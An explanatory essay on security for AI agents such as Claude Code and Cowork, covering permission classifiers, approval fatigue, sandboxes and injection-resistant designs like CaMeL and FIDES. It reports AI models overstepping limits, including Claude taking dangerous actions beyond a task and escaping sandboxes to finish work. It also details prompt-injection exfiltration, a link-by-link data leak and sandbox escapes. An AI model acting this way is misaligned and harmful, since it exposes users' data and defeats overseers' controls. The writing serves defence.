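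Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages, the assistant's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removes the assistant's explanations from this input so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because injected text arrives there. If instructions hidden in an invoice get the assistant to try to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't see the invoice, but it does see an attempt to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block it. However, the classifier can't check facts that appear only in tool results, such as who owns a file the assistant is about to delete.

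According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier does not check most file reads or most edits inside the working folder. It can therefore stop data theft mainly when the assistant tries to send something out.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer in Codex that has a narrower job, judging only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. The reviewer can read shortened tool results and look things up, which gives it more information than Claude Code's classifier has but also means an attacker's text can reach it.

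### Approval rates and fatigue

Anthropic reported in the first half of 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97 per cent. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, however, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks this difference suggests that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. If only three commands in 100 were unwanted, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 per cent. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which cannot get bored, approves about 99 per cent of the actions it receives. The approval rate for plans is also hard to compare, since people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach. To measure carelessness, a researcher has to know which of the approved actions the user should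 have stopped.

Many users don't see some permission prompts because they have changed their settings to skip them. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had permitted every command beginning with "python", which lets an assistant run almost any program outside the sandbox.

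*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering many such requests. Anthropic says it appeared in Claude Code within weeks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem with two safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second safeguard's routine questions use up the attention the person needs to catch the one dangerous action, although most people would guess that it is the safer of the two.

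People also stop reading prompts for reasons other than fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely these people checked an assistant depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the likely consequences. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the assistant more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly found that developers who watch the output and step in when necessary review approval requests less closely. This is a sensible way to catch programming mistakes, which developers can usually undo, but it works badly against data theft because nobody can undo the theft. Only 20 per cent of the developers in that study logged or audited what their assistants did.

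### The experiment with planted commands

For its August announcement, Anthropic ran an experiment in which it knew which action people should stop. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but thought the study was about coding, not approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with its classifier's decisions on the same commands.

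The published counts are enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone.

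Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt was placed at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands from their ordinary work, or not understood the commands, or not cared.

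The last possibility limits how far the result applies. The testers had no files of their own at risk and could reasonably have assumed that a study environment was safe to damage. A bookkeeper with a folder of client records might be more careful. Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, and the experiment did not measure how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked harmless ones. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous categories. Anthropic was also studying its own product, which it was about to make the default. The gap is so large that people and the classifier are still unlikely to be equally good at the task, but 13.6 per cent is not a general estimate of how often people catch a dangerous request.

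### Requests in plain language

People did much better in an experiment without company funding, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan analysed results from 113 people outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each approval prompt described the action in ordinary words.

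Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven unrequested actions. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to participants, who blocked 53.9 per cent. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40 per cent, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

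Yan's figures and Anthropic's measure different things. Someone who lets an assistant call the airport to confirm a flight may want the help, whereas nobody in Anthropic's study had a good reason to approve the planted command. Yan's participants also answered at most 18 prompts, compared with 50 or more in Anthropic's study. Still, the contrast suggests that people can refuse many requests when they understand what they are refusing. The wording of a prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts.

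The second group's results also point to a problem with having a classifier refer hard cases to the user. Yan's model referred all seven unrequested actions, so it made no mistakes on them, but the people who reviewed them approved 46 per cent, even though they had only ten prompts to read.

### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those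 in auto mode.

Anthropic let users choose their own mode instead of assigning one at random, so those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or used it for safer work.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the result depends on what the safety systems flag. Suppose the two modes had equal numbers of sessions, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 of the manual sessions and 400 of the auto sessions, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.5 per cent, almost exactly what Anthropic found, even though the two modes were equally safe. Uneven flagging could just as easily hide a larger benefit from auto mode. Anthropic does not give the session counts needed to rule out either possibility. The finding is consistent with the experiment with planted commands, but it is much weaker evidence.

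### What classifiers miss

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. No attacker was involved; Claude went too far in trying to finish a task. The classifier missed 17 per cent of these actions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft.

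Anthropic could have missed fewer thefts by accepting more interruptions. Its classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick check stopped. The quick check alone would have missed only 1.8 per cent of the thefts, but it would also have blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. The two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions.

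In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, asking Claude to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since added a list of actions that the classifier is supposed never to approve, including sending secrets outside. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or do it themselves.

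Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then ran a second test with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught. Over both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. If the original classifier also missed 12 per cent of the unseen set, the improved one missed about 8 per cent of it. The gain on unseen attacks is good evidence that the improvement was real, though Anthropic warns against taking 7 per cent as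 the miss rate in everyday use.

OpenAI's figures are similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding attacks that deleted or altered data lowered the injection figure to 90.2 per cent. They say this was mostly because the reviewer rated the damage as minor. With the reviewer, Codex stopped for a person's approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. OpenAI has not published a comparison with human reviewers, and its testers also found ways to mislead the automatic reviewer.

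Independent researchers have reported far higher miss rates on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on tasks with deliberately vague instructions, and the classifier approved most of the actions that went too far. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to find out why. In one task, the user asks the assistant to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the assistant proposes to delete a colleague's. Of 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the assistant had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again.

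| Product | Forbidden actions approved, vague request | Same, with rules stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Same, with rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules helped far more than using a stronger model, which did not reliably reduce the misses. When the assistants repeated the full tasks with the rules stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that assistants sent fewer unapproved messages once users stated their limits.

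These tasks involved no attackers. Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were more complete than anything a busy user would write. The decisions also varied by chance. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times, with the same vague requests, and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Detecting passwords sent to an unknown address should be easier for a classifier than predicting which recipients a user would accept for a summary of invoices. If the user names the permitted recipients at the start, the classifier can check each recipient against that list.

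### Automatic approval as the default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, it recommended the feature mainly to people who would otherwise turn the checks off. It wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. From 14 August 2026, arguing that such careful approval was rare, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless the user had chosen otherwise. According to the documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

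Anthropic announced that the change would extend to other Claude apps in late October, but this is harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists automatic approval as the default in the browser extension's Cowork panel, and the company's notes for Claude Science, a separate app, state on 21 October that auto mode is on wherever it is available. But its *Release notes* (2026) do not mention the wider change in any entry up to 6 November.

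People still make some of the decisions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to decide on the requests that the classifier flagged as most doubtful, possibly after hours without seeing a prompt. That might make people more attentive, but the results from Yan's second group, which also received only selected requests, give little reason to expect it.

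Willison accepted in August that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that it still let through 11 per cent of the planted commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation that auto mode resisted prompt injection than the Trajectory Labs test provided. Rehberger's successful attack on auto mode soon gave Willison another reason for caution. He doubted that any classifier could detect a malicious program if a project's own instructions presented it as a routine setup step. He decided to put more effort into running assistants without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

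## What sandboxes and network limits have stopped and missed

Keeping harmful data and tools away from an assistant, as Willison decided to do, is a form of *containment*. Containment limits what an assistant can do, whereas training and classifiers try to influence or check what it decides to do. Its limits apply regardless of how an attacker words the instructions. If malicious instructions in an invoice lead an assistant to try to open a file of passwords, it can't do so when the sandbox doesn't include that file.

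Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do, which engineers call the *blast radius*. Better models have reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as assistants get more access. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. A firm limit also protects against harm that no attacker intended. Anthropic has seen Claude models get out of a sandbox just to finish a task.

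### Three designs for three kinds of user

In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, a closed-off environment that lasts for one session. The code can read whatever is in that session, but nothing on the user's computer. The user doesn't have to judge any commands. With this design, Anthropic was mainly concerned with protecting its own systems, and customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't work on local files.

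Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because developers can usually tell what a command does. Anthropic then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which cut the number of approval prompts by 84 per cent. Commands inside the sandbox can change files only in the project folder and a few other places, and the list of approved domains starts empty.

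The limit on reading is much looser. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in the sandbox can by default read most of the computer, including files that hold login keys and cloud credentials. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and it doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. It covers only the commands Claude runs. Claude's tools for opening files and web pages follow separate permission rules, so the file-reading tool can still have access to a folder that the sandbox blocks.

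Anthropic built the third design, Cowork's local virtual machine, for office workers who couldn't be expected to judge commands. The company wanted a boundary that was always on and allowed no exceptions. The virtual machine had its own file system, and Cowork *mounted* the user's chosen folder there, making it appear to be part of that system. Users could make a folder read-only or let Claude edit its files but not delete them. The computer's stored passwords stayed outside the virtual machine.

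| Design | What the assistant's code can read | What can leave | What the user must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container (Claude chat) | Material in that session | Requests to approved domains | No individual commands |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Most of the computer, by default | Requests to domains the user has approved | Commands and new domains |
| Local virtual machine (first version of Cowork) | Chosen folders and Claude's settings folder, by design | Requests to approved domains, including Anthropic's own | Which folders to connect |

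All of these designs let an assistant read the twelve supplier invoices if its task is to summarise them. Only limits on outgoing data can then protect the invoices. Anthropic warns that any isolated environment with network access can still leak whatever the assistant can read.

### When the user pastes in the attack

The strongest argument for containment comes from Anthropic's internal phishing exercise. An employee ran a prompt from a friendly email, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude encoded a set of cloud credentials and sent them out. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so we can infer little from them about how often other prompts would work, but the model's own defences gave almost no protection against this one.

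Those defences depend on what the user appears to want, and here the theft was part of the user's request. A filter on tool results would have found nothing, because the instructions didn't arrive in a tool result. A classifier that checks whether the user authorised an upload would have classed this one as authorised. The employee had already misjudged the instructions before Claude started work.

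Anthropic's newer list of actions that its classifier should never approve includes sending secrets outside. The list avoids part of this problem because it applies regardless of what the user asked for. The classifier still has to detect that a command will send a secret, which is harder if the command encodes the secret first.

Either a file limit or a network limit would have stopped the theft, even if nobody had noticed that something was wrong. With a file limit, the assistant could not have read the credentials. They would not have been in the server container, and by design they would not have been in Cowork's virtual machine unless the employee had connected the folder that held them. A network limit would have stopped the assistant from sending the credentials to the attacker, whose address would not have been on the list of allowed addresses.

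Claude Code's standard settings fall well short of this. With the sandbox off, neither limit applies. With it on, commands can still read the credentials, and users may be able to approve connections to new domains. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, a request to a new domain produced an approval prompt unless an administrator had chosen to block such requests outright. An employee who has just pasted in "routine" setup steps may well approve the address that those steps mention. To stop this attack reliably, a company would have to block unapproved domains without prompting the user, and prevent both sandboxed commands and the file-reading tool from reading the credentials.

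After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack so colleagues could discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Approving a domain approves everything on it

A network limit prevents data theft only if the attacker can't use any of the approved addresses. In the theft from Cowork, the files left through Anthropic's own API. Approving the API so that Cowork could contact the model had also permitted uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a *capability grant*, because approving a domain permits every function that anyone can reach through it.

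Most useful domains have several functions. A developer might approve GitHub so that an assistant can download code, but anyone can also publish text there. Docker, which makes container software, warns that an agent could leak data through such a site, and Anthropic's documentation gives the same example. Superhuman's email assistant leaked data for a similar reason, through a Google domain that also hosts online forms.

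The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox can't make these distinctions. It checks the name of the site that a program requests but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish an upload from a download. Anthropic says a program may also be able to disguise which site it is contacting. Companies that need a stronger limit can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

People who use a default list of allowed domains face the same problem, even though they didn't choose the domains. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* says the standard setting for Claude Code's cloud sessions allows access to package registries and other domains on a prepared list. This is convenient because programming usually involves downloading packages. But users would need to know what each site on the list can do to judge whether any could receive stolen data. Willison called finding domains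 that attackers absolutely can't use in this way "a tricky proposition".

To grant narrower access, a proxy has to check what a request does as well as where it goes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a proxy for code repositories. The assistant gets a credential with limited powers, and the proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the assistant is changing only the branch the user configured. The proxy attaches the real login token only after these checks, and that token never enters the sandbox. Cowork's repaired proxy, which accepts only the session's own token, follows the same principle. Both need software written for one particular service, and doing the same for every domain on a long list would take a lot of work.

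Keeping tokens outside the sandbox is an especially strong protection because an assistant can't leak a secret it never had. Anthropic lets users of its cloud sessions store keys this way too. The method works for keys because they can be used on the assistant's behalf without the assistant seeing them. It can't protect invoices that an assistant has been asked to summarise, because the assistant has to read them.

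### How a choice among links leaked a name

A rule that blocks web addresses the model invents can still let stolen data out. Claude's web-fetching tool had such a rule, and the software around the model enforced it no matter how persuasive the injected text was. Willison welcomed it in September 2025 as protection against common forms of data theft.

Claude could still choose which existing address to open. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul used those choices to obtain the user's name. Paul's site claimed to need the name and offered Claude a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude followed the link for the first letter, received another set of links, and continued until it had spelled out the name, which Paul could read from the order of the requests. Claude composed none of these addresses, so every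 request complied with the rule. To make the attack harder to spot, the site showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

If each page offers $k$ links and the model follows $n$ of them in turn, its choices can distinguish

$$k^n$$

different messages, which amounts to $n \log_2 k$ bits of information. With 26 links on each page, every choice carries about 4.7 bits. A ten-letter surname needs ten requests. A 30-megabyte file, the largest that one upload could hold in Rehberger's attack, would need about 51 million.

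So the rule considerably limited how much data Paul could extract, even though he got round it. He obtained three short facts, whereas the attack on Cowork took a whole document in one request. But a slow leak is serious when the secret is short. A 40-character access key could be taken in only about 40 requests if each page had a link for every possible character.

The September 2025 developer documentation disclosed the exception that Paul used, stating that Claude could open addresses found in previously fetched pages, and warned that some risk remained. Anthropic's July 2026 fix removed the exception but made the tool somewhat less useful, since Claude can no longer use it to go from a table of contents to a chapter unless the user supplies the chapter's address or a search returns it.

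A choice among search results could in principle carry information too. This would be much harder, because an attacker would first have to get suitable pages into the results and could not offer new links after each choice.

### Two findings about Cowork's virtual machine

The Cowork theft and Paul's attack both used routes the rules allowed. In July 2026, two groups of researchers reported ways to get past the sandbox itself.

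The security company Armadin found that an attacker already running code on a Windows computer could take control of Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network limits (SiliconANGLE, *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk*, 1 July 2026). Armadin told Anthropic on 20 March. Four days later, Anthropic replied that this did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker would already need to be running code on the computer.

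That is a good answer about theft of the user's files, but a less satisfactory one about hiding, because security software has trouble inspecting what an intruder does inside a virtual machine. Armadin made a broader complaint that virtual machines used to be mainly for developers, and companies are now getting them on ordinary staff's computers. It advised companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall the desktop app. Armadin sells simulated attacks, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

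On 23 July, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that a local Cowork session on a Mac could read and change files far outside the connected folder without an approval prompt, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. They began with an ordinary session and one short message and did not need a program already running on the Mac, so Anthropic's argument doesn't apply to this finding. However, they wrote the message themselves, so the test doesn't establish that a paragraph hidden in an invoice would have had the same effect. Accomplish AI said about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed, a figure that counts people running local sessions, not victims.

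This finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account from May, which said that the virtual machine could see nothing on the computer except the mounted folders. TechRadar reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that Accomplish AI advised sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine instead of the whole disk. The virtual machine evidently had access to the rest of the disk, and only permissions inside the virtual machine kept the assistant out. If Cowork had shared only the connected folders, an attacker who defeated those permissions would have found nothing else to read.

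Willison had praised the May account because he often finds sandbox products too poorly documented to know how far to trust them. The praise was reasonable, since few companies publish this much about their own failures. But even a detailed account describes what engineers meant the sandbox to block, and outsiders still had to attack it to find out what it actually blocked.

The two findings only partly support a lesson Anthropic drew in May. It wrote that widely used components, such as virtual machine software, had held up, while the parts it had built itself had failed. Armadin's finding fits, because the weakness was in how Anthropic's own Windows service handled requests. Accomplish AI's attack fits less well, because it started with a flaw in Linux, a widely used component, though Anthropic's decision about how to share the disk made that flaw much more serious.

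Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative" and did not fix the problem directly. The next version of Cowork avoided the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default, so far fewer people should now depend on the local virtual machine. The Next Web warned that people who still ran Cowork locally remained exposed unless they tightened their own settings.

In the new arrangement, a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers has no direct connection to the user's disk. The desktop app fetches files for it, and Anthropic says the app checks each request against the user's permissions. Code that escaped from the virtual machine would no longer be running on the user's computer. But the limit on which local files Claude can read now depends on the app's check, which is another part that Anthropic built itself.

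The Next Web noted that researchers had escaped the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI that month, as well as Cowork's.

### What isolation costs

In a statement reprinted in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic listed users' complaints about the local virtual machine as reasons for the move to the cloud. It took up disk space and reduced battery life and speed, and work stopped when users closed the laptop. He gave safety as a reason for having used the virtual machine originally, but did not list it as a reason for the move.

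Anthropic had already loosened the original design because it was unreliable. At first the whole assistant ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't help the user find out why. The company moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the code. One advantage of the original design was that no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to make exceptions to its limits. Claude Code has always had such a program, and injected text or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox.

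Local connectors used to run inside the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and tended to break after it was updated. They now run outside it with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so a company can restrict Cowork's code carefully and still have a connector that can open every file. Developers can avoid this with Claude Code by running the entire program, including connectors, in a container or virtual machine, but a connector that needs a local database may then be unable to reach it.

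Ordinary tools cause similar trouble. Docker's software doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests that developers who need it list it as an exception and run it outside. In the May 2026 version, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran commands without it, unless someone had changed a setting. This is understandable because people want the product to keep working, but a user who misses the warning will think the commands are sandboxed when they aren't.

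Many companies install software that watches each employee's computer for signs of an intruder. The isolation that confined Claude to Cowork's virtual machine also prevented this software from seeing what happened inside, so it could detect only that the machine was running. Anthropic let administrators retrieve records afterwards but conceded that this was not the same as live monitoring. If a poisoned document caused a theft, the security team might not have learned about it until they had those records.

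Working in the cloud has its own drawbacks. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that very large files may be slower to work with, and that working files Claude doesn't hand back are lost when the session ends. In the newest version, which combines Cowork with ordinary chat, users can't choose to run tasks locally.

When Claude operates the user's screen directly, it clicks and types in the same programs the user does, and Anthropic acknowledges that no sandbox separates it from what is on the screen. Claude asks before using each application for the first time, but a link it clicks in a permitted application can open in one the user never approved.

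## Designs that limit what untrusted data can influence

A sandbox can block an assistant's access to files that a task doesn't need, but a model that processes a supplier's invoice still has to read the supplier's text. Several research groups have therefore redesigned the assistant's loop. They assume that hostile text will sometimes deceive a model, so they write rules into the surrounding program to limit what the deceived model can do.

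### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the earliest of these designs. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2, then displays VAR2 when the privileged model issues that command. The privileged model never receives the email's text, so if the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the instruction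 reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

The controller may let the privileged model read an answer chosen from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because an attacker can't fit instructions into such an answer.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user still sees the quarantined model's output, which could include a request to paste a block of scrambled text into a website. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, so it would not have stopped the prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted in.

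### An invoice in CaMeL

In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* identified another gap. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The privileged model has to rely on the quarantined model to find the address. An instruction hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the document then goes to the attacker even though the privileged model's plan hasn't changed.

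DeepMind's system, CaMeL, deals with this by recording where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. A planner receives the user's request, but none of the files or emails, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the request "Send the total from this invoice to my accountant", the program might look like this:

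```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
total   = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice, output=number)
address = find_contact("accountant")
send_email(to=address, body=total)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send every file in the folder to an outside address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line.

1. It reads the invoice and tags the contents as coming from an outside source.
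2. It gives the invoice to the quarantined model, which may well be deceived. But that model can't open other files or send anything, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. The number inherits the invoice's tag.
3. It looks up the accountant's address in the user's contacts, which the policy treats as a trusted source.
4. Before sending the email, it checks the policy, which allows emails only to addresses from trusted sources. The accountant's address passes.

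The hidden instruction has no effect because the program contains no step that sends other files. If the accountant isn't in the user's contacts, the user might say to take the address from the invoice. Line 3 would then query the quarantined model for the address, and the model could return the attacker's. Because that address carries the invoice's tag, the check in step 4 would block the email or ask the user to approve it. Willison's original design had no such check.

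A false total still gets through, because the assistant can't do the task unless the policy lets the body of the email depend on the invoice. If the hidden text makes the quarantined model report 48,000 instead of 4,800, the accountant will receive the wrong figure. The interpreter tracks where the number came from but can't check whether it is correct. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can rewrite that message, though it can't add a new action.

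CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan or supply a value where the policy forbids values from that source. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is genuine, the interpreter and tools work correctly, and someone has written a suitable policy.

The design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model can be smaller than the planner and may be able to run on the user's own computer, in which case the company that supplies the planner never receives the files.

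### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses an older technique from computer security. *Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and blocks actions that the labels forbid. In FIDES, one label records whether data is trusted or untrusted, and another records who may read it. When the assistant derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the program combines their labels:

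$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means that the result gets the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both originals. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Chloe may receive a summary of both.

FIDES checks these labels against two main rules before each tool call. Under the trusted-action rule, the assistant can take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. Under the permitted-flow rule, it can send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The permitted-flow rule doesn't prevent injection on its own. A hostile email could still make the assistant send a contract, but only to someone allowed to read it.

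The planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's writes the whole program in advance. FIDES hides untrusted results from the planner in variables, as in Willison's design. The planner can read a variable, but this makes its context untrusted, and the trusted-action rule blocks payments and similar actions from then on. The planner can often avoid this by asking a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A policy may allow the planner to act on the answer, because one bit is too little to contain an instruction. But a hostile email can still control the answer.

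The labels also help against the forged records that Choi and colleagues studied. The program attaches labels before any model reads the text, so a fake email record inside the body of a real email stays labelled untrusted, however well it imitates a trusted one. The quarantined model may still process the forgery as a real record and return a false value, but that value will also be labelled untrusted.

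Costa and colleagues prove that their approach can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means that secret data never flows directly to a place where an attacker can observe it. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from which actions the assistant takes or when it takes them. Ayush Paul inferred a user's name from the order in which Claude followed his links. The trusted-action rule could block such an attack only if the policy counted opening a web page as a consequential action. A stronger guarantee would have prevented the assistant from taking almost any visible action after reading something secret.

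The proof also assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't apply to hostile connectors like the one Invariant Labs built.

### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL and FIDES are meant for assistants that do many kinds of work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for narrower tasks. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle.

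| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
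| Dual LLM | Only a model without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that this model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt from the context after the model has chosen an action | Affect the choice of action |

In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and returns only a limited answer. In the researchers' example, an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, so the separate model answers only whether each file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could have done the same with a real invoice. The protection works only if the next model attaches the files without reading them, because otherwise the hostile text would reach a model that can send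 email.

An assistant could use the same pattern to add up the twelve supplier invoices. A separate quarantined model would read each invoice and return one number, and ordinary code would calculate the sum. Malicious instructions in one invoice could make its model return a false amount, but that model could not read or alter the other eleven invoices.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that developers can apply without writing an interpreter. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule is that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*,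 an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

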